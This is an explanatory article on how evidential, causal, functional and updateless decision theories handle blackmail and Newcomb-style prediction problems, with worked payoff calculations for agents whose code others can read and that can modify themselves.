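# Blackmail resistance in updateless and other decision theories for self-modifying agents

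## Decision theories, predictors and what it means to resist a threat

A decision theory is a rule for which option an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. Since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, much of the argument over which rule is right has been about cases in which someone predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction. Blackmail can be such a case, because a blackmailer who can predict who will give in has a reason to threaten only those people. A rule that picks the least harmful response to each threat after it is made may therefore attract threats.

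The agent may be a person, a firm or a state, but the literature deals mostly with computer programs, because other parties can read a program to predict what it will do, and a program may be able to rewrite itself. Much of this literature comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, and from the forum LessWrong. Researchers study which decision theories leave an agent open to threats, which ones an agent would switch to if it could, and what an agent loses in other situations by being hard to threaten.

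### The parts of a threat

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on preventing threats that could cause suffering on a vast scale, gives an example in which Alice and Bob own $10,000 each and every dollar matters to them equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

Alice demands D = $1,000 from Bob. If he refuses and she presses, the damage to him is L = $10,000. Pressing costs Alice c = $500. Her forecast of Bob is the probability p that he will pay.

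Suppose Alice will certainly press if Bob refuses. Then threatening him earns her pD − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive when p exceeds c/(D + c). With these figures, the threshold is one third. Alice has a use for the forecast because pressing costs her c. If pressing were free, she could threaten everybody and lose nothing on the people who refuse. If it cost her $9,000, she would need to be more than 90% sure that Bob would give in before threatening him.

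Once the threat has arrived, Bob compares D ($1,000) with L ($10,000) and pays because D is smaller. Alice's forecast doesn't affect this comparison. But before she threatened Bob, she forecast what he would do if threatened. This disposition may have existed long before he had heard of her. If she forecasts well, Bob loses $1,000 if he is disposed to pay and nothing if he is disposed to refuse.

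Ordinary life supplies a different reason to refuse, which is that people who pay get more threats. The essay points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost far more than $10,000 for this reason. No decision theory has any trouble with that, since future losses are plain consequences of paying. The test cases therefore take reputation away, usually by making the encounter a single one, so that any reason left for refusing has to come from the forecast. The simplest cases also stipulate that the threatener will carry out the threat. (Whether Alice, having met with a refusal, would really spend $500 to gain nothing depends on her decision theory, and a serious treatment has to ask about that too.)

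### Four decision theories

The main theories agree that an agent should maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the expected utility of an act a, after observations x, as

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is how much the agent values an outcome, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of that outcome in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does a. The theories differ over the hooked arrow, that is, over what else the agent should suppose to be different when it supposes that it acts differently.

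Under evidential decision theory (EDT) the arrow is ordinary conditional probability. The agent picks the act that maximises

E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

where V is the value of the outcome and E its expectation. The agent treats its own act as a piece of evidence about the world and chooses the act that would be the best news.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. The agent maximises

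E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

The do operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply it, one draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects, cuts every arrow into the act, sets the act to a, and recomputes only the act's direct and indirect effects.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, performs the same surgery at a different place in the graph. The agent maximises

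E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's probabilities, G is its graph of what depends on what, and FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the agent's decision function on those inputs. The graph has to show everything that depends on that function, including things the agent's body never touches. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 because both compute the same sum. Similarly, somebody who models an agent accurately is computing the agent's decision function, so their forecast varies with the function's output.

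FDT's formula also uses the observation x differently. EDT and CDT agents condition on x, discarding every possibility that does not fit what they have seen. An FDT agent uses x only to determine which input to its decision function it is considering. It can therefore weigh scenarios in which it would have seen something else if its function had returned a different output. The weak point is the graph, because building one requires logical counterfactuals, which suppose that an algorithm returns an output it does not in fact return. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of these counterfactuals.

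Updateless decision theory (UDT) is older than FDT and close to it. Wei Dai proposed it in 2009 in a LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which puts the reader in the place of an algorithm that has access to its own source code S, receives a string X holding all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y. The unit of choice in the developed theory is a policy, a mapping from every possible observation to an action. In the form that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives it, the algorithm first computes for every mapping f

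EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where E ranges over the possible courses of events and M(f, E) is the weight that E gets if the algorithm implements f. It finds the mapping f* with the highest total, and only then looks at its input and returns f*(X). The sum contains no X. The agent judges whole policies by its prior, the probabilities it held before the observations in question, and afterwards simply looks up what the best policy says. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe this as doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to do. They add a limit: it only makes sense if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation, and a realistic agent has to be able to think of new ones.

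It is hard to say how much FDT and UDT differ. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that their preferred version of FDT, like UDT, chooses policies instead of single acts, and that as far as they can tell this distinction matters only in some problems with several agents.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy, who has already left, put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

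An EDT agent judges each choice by what it would indicate. Given that it takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $999,000 at this step, which looks like a mistake.) Given that it takes both, the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so it takes one box. But if the agent is already certain that it will take both, taking one box has probability zero, the conditional expectation is undefined, and the rule leaves the agent taking both.

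A CDT agent reasons that the contents of the opaque box are already fixed, so its choice does not change the probability q that the box is full. Taking only the opaque box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the agent usually finds the opaque box empty and gets only $1,000.

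An FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision function. Setting the output to "one box" changes both the agent's act and the predictor's forecast of it, which makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full. The expected totals are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as for EDT, but FDT reaches them because the forecast depends on the function, not merely because it is correlated with the act. A UDT agent observes nothing before choosing, so its only policies are "take one" and "take both". These have the same expected totals, so it takes one box.

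With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher expected value under EDT, FDT and UDT whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the argument doesn't require 99% accuracy.

| Theory | What the agent supposes to be different | Does an observation rule out possibilities? | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | the act, and everything it is evidence for | yes | one box |
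| CDT | the act, and everything it causes | yes | both boxes |
| FDT | the output of the decision function, wherever anyone runs or predicts it | no | one box |
| UDT | the whole policy, judged from the prior | no | one box |

Newcomb's problem thus separates CDT from the other three theories but does not distinguish those three from one another. Their differences are easier to see in a causal graph that includes the agent's decision procedure, as in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023). For each ordinary variable, such as the decision, the prediction or the payoff, the paper adds a second variable for the mechanism that governs it. The mechanism for the decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from that rule to the mechanism for the prediction, because the predictor bases her forecast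 on what sort of agent she faces.

On this graph each theory becomes a simple operation. CDT cuts the link between the rule and the decision, so changing the decision gives the agent no information about the forecast. EDT leaves every link in place, so the decision is evidence about the rule, and through the rule about the forecast and the money. FDT intervenes on the rule itself and does not condition on observations. MacDermott and colleagues classify theories as evidential, causal or functional, and as either "updateful" (choosing an act, given what the agent has observed) or "updateless" (choosing the decision rule, without conditioning on observations). Of the six resulting theories, only ordinary CDT takes both boxes. Even updateless CDT takes one, because the rule has an ordinary causal influence on the prediction. Updateless CDT still differs from FDT because it treats a change in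 the rule as a change in this one physical agent, while FDT treats it as a change everywhere the same code runs.

The graphs also clarify cases in which the agent sees a forecast before acting. If the forecast depends on the act and the act depends on the observed forecast, the arrows form a circle, and a contrary agent could falsify any prediction. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the forecast depend on the agent's rule, so the predictor works out what the agent would do if it saw a given thing. A threat has this form, since the target sees a message that exists because somebody asked what the target would do on seeing it. In the original Newcomb's problem, moving from updateful to updateless changes only CDT's verdict. When the agent sees something that depends on a forecast, the same move can also change the verdicts of evidential and functional theories.

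### Agents that others can read and that can rewrite themselves

People forecast one another from track records, faces and gossip, which are evidence of what a person has done in situations that have already come up. A forecaster with an agent's source code can run the program, or reason about it, on an input it has never received. A would-be blackmailer can give a copy of the agent the blackmail letter and see whether the copy pays. This works even if the original has never met a blackmailer, and the original gains nothing by announcing that it never pays if its code would make it pay.

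MacDermott and colleagues say the thought experiments bear more on AI systems than on humans because other agents can copy or inspect a system's source code or model weights, while humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes programmers who know their system's inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them, which is enough to put the system in a Newcomb-like problem.

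A forecaster that also chooses what to tell the agent can, as Demski and Garrabrant note, consider how the agent would respond to each possible statement and make the one that produces the response it wants. But it can choose only among the responses the agent would give, and the agent can arrange those to its own advantage. Most of the blackmail cases depend on which of the two gains the advantage.

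A self-modifying agent can rewrite its own decision procedure or goals. A decision theory is reflectively stable if it would not recommend its own replacement. CDT is not reflectively stable, as Newcomb's problem shows. If a CDT agent is offered a change that will make it take one box, and the predictor has not yet examined it, CDT recommends accepting because the change causes the predictor to fill the box. Once the predictor has left, CDT advises against the same change because it would only cost the agent $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares write that, in general, a CDT agent would stop using CDT for future dilemmas but keep using it for those already under way. They count this against the theory, and report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept the inconsistency over time as rational. They claim only that FDT is stable in problems of a certain kind,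 "so far as we know".

Soares and Fallenstein argue against relying on a capable agent to repair its own decision theory. An agent judges proposed changes by its current theory, so a flaw in that theory can also be a flaw in the repairs. Self-modification also carries other risks. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe that an agent which makes itself smarter must vouch for a successor whose actions it cannot work out in advance, because a successor it could predict that way would not be smarter.

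### Three senses of resistance

"Resisting threats" can mean at least three things. The simplest is refusal, where the agent receives a threat and does not give in. Another is deterrence, where no threat arrives because the would-be threatener expects no profit from making one. The third is low average loss, where the agent loses less on average, across everything that might happen, than it would with any other disposition.

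With a perfect forecaster who threatens only those who will pay, the three senses of resistance coincide, because an agent disposed to refuse gets no threats and loses nothing. They can differ when the forecaster makes mistakes. Suppose Alice always threatens people who would pay, and mistakenly threatens people who would refuse with probability e. A payer loses D every time, and a refuser loses e × L on average, so refusing costs less only if e is smaller than D/L. For Bob that ratio is one tenth. If Alice mistakes a refuser for a payer in 5% of cases, refusing costs Bob $500 on average, against $1,000 for paying. If she is wrong 20% of the time, refusing costs him $2,000 on average, more than paying, though a policy of never paying still counts as resistance in the first sense.

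Deterrence also depends on facts about Alice that have nothing to do with Bob's decision theory. If pressing her button has no downside for her, or if she doesn't predict what Bob will do, his refusal to give in won't deter her. Bob might also escape threats for reasons unrelated to how well he reasons, such as having no money.

FDT and UDT agents aim for low average loss, so they refuse blackmail when forecasts are good and the demand is not too small compared with the damage. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent pays when the forecaster errs often enough, so FDT does not always rule out giving in to blackmail.

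### What counts as doing well

Defenders of taking both boxes accept that people who take one usually end up richer. David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, named this challenge to his own side "Why ain'cha rich?", as in "if you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" The standard answer is that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. By the time the agent chooses, the box is already full or empty, and in either case taking both yields $1,000 more than taking one. On this view, the predictor's bad treatment of rational people does not show that they chose wrongly. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, takes this position on a version in which both boxes are transparent. He holds that taking both is rational there, although most people who do so leave with $1,000 and nearly all who irrationally take one leave with a million. He attributes the disagreement to Yudkowsky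 and Soares measuring how good a whole pattern of behaviour is for the agent.

Once Bob has received the threat, refusing leaves him $9,000 worse off than giving in, so it is a mistake if judged only by what follows. If it is judged as part of a disposition to refuse, the occasional $10,000 loss is acceptable because that disposition makes such threats rare.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that winning is not always evidence of rationality. A predictor could enrich only those people who follow the rule of picking whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and that would not make the rule a good one. But that predictor rewards people for how they reach their decisions, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the decision will be, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box, for whatever reason. They also argue that a CDT agent with advance warning would gladly bind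 itself to take one box, and that it seems odd for a theory to recommend the binding but reject the act. A defender of CDT can answer that this is consistent, because binding oneself has good effects and the later act itself has none.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the same recommendations can be reached without a rival decision theory. It suggests treating the pull towards one-boxing as a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self, and holds that this is much less counterintuitive.

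For someone designing an agent, the question is easier than the discussion above suggests. The designer chooses a disposition, and the obvious way to judge a disposition is by its average results. Soares and Fallenstein point out that even CDT prescribes building agents that refuse a blackmailer who can foresee refusal, although it prescribes paying once the blackmail has arrived. The remaining dispute is about what an agent should do after it has received the letter, and further calculation won't settle it because both sides accept the same figures.

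### Fair problems

Comparing decision theories by their average results requires choosing which problems to average over. For any theory, one can invent a problem in which it does badly. A mind reader might give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and FDT agents would not get the money. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every conceivable problem, and they limit their claim for FDT to what they call fair problems, those in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair by this test. They report that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

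The word "intuitively" is a problem because fairness has no agreed formal definition. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of why one is hard to find. In their example, a game punishes any agent that acts as a copy of an FDT agent does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent can never avoid it, while agents that follow other theories may. The natural remedy is to give every agent its own version of the game, in which it must act differently from a copy of itself. But nobody has a general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another. Until somebody finds one, the claim that FDT wins all fair problems is a conjecture supported by examples, and its defenders may dismiss a counterexample as unfair.

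The informal test at least separates some fair threats from unfair ones. A blackmailer who targets agents because they run FDT is unfair to them. A blackmailer who threatens only the agents it expects to pay is fair, and agents disposed to refuse do better against it. An attacker who strikes only the agents it expects to refuse is also fair, but agents disposed to pay do better against that attacker.

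## The truthful letter that makes evidential decision theory pay

Soares and Fallenstein describe a problem they call Evidential Blackmail, in which an EDT agent loses enormous sums to someone who tells it only the truth. The problem is fair in the informal sense, because the other party responds only to what the agent would do.

An AI system trades on the stock market and has grown rich. It hears rumours about the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and gives a probability of 0.4% to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty has the agent's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, then works out whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message, and sends the message if exactly one of these is true:

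- there is no scandal, and the agent would pay
- there is a scandal, and the agent would refuse

In the message the researcher explains this whole procedure, without revealing which of the two is true, and asks for the $100 million.

Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with a homeowner who has heard a rumour of termites. An infestation would cost her $1,000,000, and the letter writer asks for $1,000. They call this version XOR blackmail, after "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Later writers use the name for both versions.

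### What the agent does when the letter arrives

An EDT agent conditions on having the message and on each act in turn. If it has the message and pays, there is no scandal. If it has the message and refuses, there is one. Its expected values are therefore

E(V | message, pay) = −$100 million

E(V | message, refuse) = −$150 million

and it pays. The 0.4% has dropped out of the calculation. However unlikely the scandal was, a perfect forecast and an honest sender leave only two consistent combinations, and the agent picks the one that would be better news. The researcher can foresee this, and collects $100 million whenever there is no scandal.

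A CDT agent reasons that paying can't change whether there has been a scandal. Let q be the probability it gives to the scandal after reading the message. It expects to lose q × $150 million + $100 million if it pays and q × $150 million if it refuses, so it refuses. An agent that knows it will refuse can infer that the scandal is real (q = 1), but this gives it no reason to lose another $100 million.

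An FDT agent also refuses, because it reasons that a different output of its decision function would change whether the message arrives, but not whether there is a scandal. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) works this out for the termite version. If t is the probability of an infestation, the paper gives the expected utility of paying as −$1,001,000 × t − $1,000 × (1 − t), and that of refusing as −$1,000,000 × t. The figure for paying is slightly off, because an agent that would pay gets no letter when it has termites, and so loses only $1,000,000 in that case. Paying is then worse by $1,000 × (1 − t) instead of a flat $1,000, so refusing is still better unless termites are certain.

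Yudkowsky and Soares contrast CDT and FDT by asking an agent that has received the letter and has termites what would have happened if it had paid. The CDT agent answers that it would still have received the letter and had termites, and would also have lost $1,000. In that scenario, a supposedly perfect predictor has made a mistake. The FDT agent answers that no letter would have come. Both agents refuse to pay here, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the CDT agent's answer shows the flaw that makes it fail in other problems.

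### What each disposition loses on average

The four possible outcomes of Evidential Blackmail are these:

| Disposition | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | message arrives, loses $100 million | no message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuses | no message, loses nothing | message arrives, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The average loss, in millions of dollars, is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 for the agent that pays and 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 for the agent that refuses. Scandals cost each agent $0.6 million on average, and the paying agent's other $99.6 million goes to the researcher.

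Among agents that have received the message, those that pay lose $100 million and those that refuse lose $150 million, which a defender of EDT might cite in its favor. But the researcher writes to payers only when there is no scandal and to refusers only when there is one, so the difference mostly reflects when each type gets a message. The argument is also awkward for defenders of EDT because the case for taking one box in Newcomb's problem rests on how people of each disposition do across everything that may happen to them. By that measure, agents that pay do far worse here.

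An evidential reasoner can avoid the loss by choosing a policy before any message arrives. At that point, its policy is no evidence about the scandal, which has a probability of 0.4% whether the policy is to pay or to refuse. The expected losses are therefore the ones in the table, and the reasoner prefers a policy of refusing.

The scandal and the agent's disposition become correlated only once the agent conditions on the message, because together they determine whether the researcher sends it. (Similarly, if a car won't start, learning that the tank is full makes a flat battery more likely, although fuel and batteries are unrelated in general.) An agent therefore makes the mistake only if it both updates on the message and treats its act as evidence. A CDT agent updates but doesn't treat its act as evidence, so it refuses to pay. An agent that chooses its policy evidentially, without updating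 on the message, also refuses.

This also makes EDT reflectively unstable. Before the message arrives, an EDT agent would give up almost $99.6 million to bind itself to refuse, but once it has the message, it would rather not be bound. Soares and Fallenstein add a general argument for choosing policies. An agent that does so can always act as if it had conditioned on its observations, but the reverse isn't always possible.

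### When the forecast is imperfect

Making the predictor fallible makes a large difference in the original version, although Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible one for simplicity and call the substitution a trivial exercise. Suppose the researcher forecasts the agent correctly 99% of the time, whether or not there is a scandal. An agent that would refuse then gets the message if there is a scandal and the forecast is right (0.004 × 0.99 = 0.00396), or if there is no scandal and the forecast is wrong (0.996 × 0.01 = 0.00996). Given the message and a refusal, the probability of a scandal is only about 28%. Refusing has an expected loss of about $43 million and paying costs $100 million, so even an EDT agent refuses. With these stakes, an EDT agent pays only if the researcher is right more than about 99.8% of the time.

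The termite version is harder to escape because the demand is only a thousandth of the damage. If the chance of termites is again 0.4%, an EDT agent pays any letter writer who forecasts its response correctly more than about 53% of the time. When the demand is small enough, an EDT agent pays even an unreliable predictor, so the reasonable objection that nobody predicts perfectly does little to defend EDT.

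### Self-knowledge and ratification

Philosophers have long tried to stop EDT agents from confusing evidence with influence. The standard example is the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition that makes people like smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A simple EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Ellery Eells replied that the lesion influences the choice through the agent's desires, which the agent can observe. Once the agent has noticed its craving (the "tickle"), smoking gives it no further evidence of the lesion. Richard Jeffrey proposed a different remedy, ratification, in which an agent should choose only an option it would still prefer if it supposed that it had finally decided on that option.

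Yudkowsky and Soares accept that either remedy can produce a version of EDT that smokes, but they deny that either helps with the letter. An agent that knows it will pay is confident that its house has no termites. But when it considers refusing, it conditions on having a truthful letter and refusing, which together imply termites. It therefore still prefers to pay, so paying is ratifiable. An agent that has decided to refuse believes it has termites. But when it considers paying, it conditions on the letter and paying, which together imply no termites. It therefore prefers to pay, so refusing is not ratifiable.

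They argue that the agent can avoid paying only if it gives paying a probability of exactly zero, which leaves the conditional expectation undefined. They borrow James Joyce's reply that we can't call EDT the right theory of choice if an EDT agent does well only when somebody else has worked out the best act and convinced the agent that it will choose that act.

Leaving a little uncertainty about the act doesn't help in general either. In another of their cases, an agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make it do the opposite of what it would otherwise do, in which case it will need a $1,000 check-up. An EDT agent that expects to take the $1 regards taking the $100 as a sign of a cosmic ray, so it takes the $1.

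Still, the claim that self-knowledge doesn't help with the letter seems too strong. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the tickle defence and ratification make an EDT agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The usual explanation is that the predictor's forecast and the act both come from the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that can observe these already knows what the predictor probably forecast, so the act gives it no further evidence.

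The same could happen here. Suppose the letter writer forecasts from the agent's settled inclination, and the agent can observe that inclination. If the agent is inclined to pay, the letter shows that there are no termites, and a last-minute refusal, which the letter writer did not foresee, saves $1,000. If the agent is inclined to refuse, the letter shows that there are termites, and a last-minute payment wastes $1,000. In both cases refusing is better news. This reasoning fails if we assume that the forecast matches the final act, including any last-minute change. The infallible predictor in the original story guarantees that match, but an ordinary forecaster may not.

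This gives a defender of EDT a possible reply, but an agent that refuses the letter on these grounds also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and forgoes the million that made EDT attractive. Soares and Fallenstein judge the attempts to patch EDT by letting the agent reconsider "largely unsuccessful to date".

### An agent that may be inside the forecast

Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, gives a different reply, in which the agent keeps the million. He supposes that the researcher predicts the agent's choice by simulating it. The simulation would be useless if the simulated agent could tell that it was in one, so an agent reading the message can't be sure that it is the real one. He suggests that this uncertainty makes the agent's reasoning "more updateless". The researcher has to show the simulated agent the message whether or not there is a scandal,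 so reading the message no longer proves that the researcher really sent it.

Whether this is enough depends on how the agent reasons about copies of itself. Assume the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. On one view, having more copies in a possible world doesn't make that world more probable. Since at least one copy reads the message in every case, the probability of a scandal stays at 0.4%, and the agent refuses in both versions of the story.

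A rival view, the Self-Indication Assumption, gives a possible world more weight the more observers in it share the agent's experience. If the agent would refuse, two copies read the message when there is a scandal and only one when there is none, which raises the probability of a scandal to about 0.8%. If it would pay, the numbers of copies are reversed and the probability falls to about 0.2%. Refusing therefore looks like bad news again, though much milder than before. This 0.6-percentage-point difference is worth about $0.9 million in the scandal case, which doesn't justify paying $100 million. If the prior probability of termites is also 0.4%, the same difference is worth about $6,000, so the agent pays the $1,000.

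Treutlein's reply thus rescues EDT in the termite version only on some views about copies, and the post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends combining EDT with any of several views, including the one on which the reply fails. The reply also needs a predictor who runs a simulation. If the researcher can tell that the agent pays by reading its code, without running it, the prediction gives the agent no reason to doubt that it is real.

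### Managing the news

David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT endorses "an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that the agent acts to get good news rather than to make things better. Levinstein and Soares consider XOR blackmail fatal to EDT for this reason, though they expect some readers to be tempted to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that the case supports Lewis's charge but think a better case is available.

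Lewis had relied on Newcomb's problem, which they consider a poor test. FDT agents also take one box, because they count the forecast among the things their decision influences, so one-boxing doesn't prove that an agent is managing the news. A better test would be an act that is valuable only for the news it brings and that the rival theories all reject.

In the example, kidnappers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will release John unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is green with probability 90% after heads and red with probability 90% after tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to guarantee that the light is red in any later round. The kidnappers wipe his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

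Paying can't change how the coin landed. But if John is someone who doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, he may be in the second round, looking at a light he rigged himself, so the red light is weaker evidence of torture. Paying therefore lowers the probability he assigns to torture, and an EDT agent that dreads torture enough will pay.

The size of this effect depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in, and on one minority view there is no effect. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by making one light bright and the other dim, in an order set by a second coin flip, so that John never has the same experience twice. The probability of torture is then 90% if he doesn't pay and about 86.7% if he does.

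They prefer this case because the only predictor in it is John, who knows how he will act, and because he pays to spoil a signal. They also hold that the tickle defence doesn't apply, because John's actual choice matters, not any feeling that precedes it. The challenge "Why ain'cha rich?" counts against EDT here, because the kidnappers torture people who pay exactly as often as people who don't.

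Ratification is harder to dismiss. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that it would plausibly change the EDT agent's verdict, but reject it because it sometimes forbids every available act. They also report that the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, reserves the word "ostrich-like" for theories that would have people manipulate their beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but don't think the choice of word affects their argument.

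They locate the flaw in one term of EDT's formula. An EDT agent weighs background facts it can't influence, K, by their probability given the act, Pr(K | A), where a CDT agent uses Pr(K). But John's case, like the letter, depends on updating as well as evidential reasoning. If John chose a policy before seeing any light, he would give torture a probability of 50% whether his policy was to pay or not, so he would keep his dollar. Both cases therefore count against combining evidential reasoning with updating, but they don't settle which of the two an agent should give up. Someone attached to evidential reasoning can keep it and choose policies before seeing the evidence.

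### Whether the letter is blackmail

In a note signed EY, Yudkowsky objects that XOR blackmail isn't what people normally understand by "blackmail". In his version, the letter writer says of the termites, "I didn't put it there".

The objection seems right. When Alice threatened Bob, she could press a button that would cost him $10,000. The letter writer also makes a demand, but does nothing to the homeowner if she refuses, so she is no worse off than if no letter had come, and may be better off. Yudkowsky points out that an agent known to refuse can get the letter only when it has termites, so for that agent the letter is a free and reliable warning. An honest letter writer gains nothing directly by sending it to such an agent, except perhaps a reputation that helps with EDT agents. The name describes only how the situation looks to an EDT agent, which treats refusing as if it would bring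 the termites.

Refusing the letter is weak evidence that an agent can resist threats, because a CDT agent refuses it but still pays when paying would prevent the damage.

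## The threat made only to agents who would pay

A threatener who will do real damage is a harder case for a decision theory than the letter writer. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, Counterfactual Blackmail, a CDT agent loses as much as an EDT agent.

As before, the agent is a rich trading program, and an honest researcher has its source code and can predict it perfectly. This time the researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million within that day. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only once quite sure that the agent will pay. The agent would then get a message with proof of the release and a demand for the money.

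Yudkowsky and Soares retell this with smaller sums as Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent, and a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the agent within 24 hours can stop it. She starts the program if and only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

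In both stories a machine carries out the threat, so the agent can't hope that the threatener will back down. The threateners also have good reason to forecast carefully, since a refusal hurts them as much as it hurts the agent. If c is the threatener's own loss after a refusal, Alice's threshold for making a threat, c/(D + c), is 60% for the virus and about 99.9% for the incriminating program.

### Why CDT and EDT agents pay

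When the message arrives, a CDT agent compares what each act would cause and treats everything earlier as fixed, including the release of the virus. It will lose $100 million if it pays and at least $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. The researcher can work this out in advance and therefore releases the virus.

An EDT agent conditions on the message and on each act in turn, and gets the same two figures. (If the predictor is perfect, an agent that is sure to refuse never gets the message, so the expected value of refusing is undefined. Any small chance of error makes it defined.) CDT and EDT agree here because paying prevents the damage. They disagreed about the truthful letter because paying achieved nothing in that case.

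Suppose someone offers the agent a device that will bind it to refuse, before the researcher has looked at its code. If the agent has the device, the researcher will foresee a refusal and won't release the virus. A CDT agent wants the device because installing it changes the researcher's forecast, and an EDT agent wants it because having it is evidence that the virus won't be released. If the agent is certain that the researcher will come, it expects to lose $100 million without the device, so it will pay up to that much for it. If it thinks the probability is 1%, it will pay up to $1 million.

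But if an agent with the device installed somehow received the message anyway, it would pay up to $50 million to have the device removed. In Mechanical Blackmail, the agent would pay up to $1,000 to be bound and up to $999,000 to be released. Its preferences about money are the same at both times, but it holds different facts fixed when it compares its options. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its way of constructing hypotheticals, and say that a CDT agent's target drifts over time.

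Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Simon Burgess with observing that CDT recommends paying for commitments of this kind. They use this observation to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem. A CDT agent would bind itself in advance to take one box, but not to give up smoking, because that would not change its chance of cancer. The predictor, unlike the lesion, responds to what the agent will do, and so does a blackmailer who forecasts how her targets will act.

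### Choosing a policy before the message

An agent that uses policy selection doesn't need the device. The only part of its policy that matters here is what it does if the message arrives:

| Policy | Researcher's forecast | Is the virus released? | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the message | The agent will pay | Yes | $100 million |
| Refuse on receiving the message | The agent will refuse | No | Nothing |

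The agent chooses the policy of refusing and follows it even if the message comes. Soares and Fallenstein say that, in a sense, the agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction.

An updateless CDT agent refuses too, because its policy is a cause of the forecast here, as it was in Newcomb's problem. (It runs into trouble if the blackmailer took a copy of the code before the agent had a chance to rewrite itself.)

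An FDT agent gets to the same place through its graph. In Mechanical Blackmail the graph has one variable for the output of the decision function on receiving the letter and another for its output when no letter comes. The agent holding the letter sets the first of these variables to each value in turn:

- If the output is "pay", the agent almost certainly gets the letter and loses $1,000.
- If the output is "refuse", the agent would almost certainly lose $1,000,000 on getting the letter, but it almost certainly doesn't get one.

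The agent prefers the second hypothetical and refuses to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares add that it would not want to switch temporarily to CDT, even after receiving the letter, because an algorithm that made such switches would be a tempting target for blackmail.

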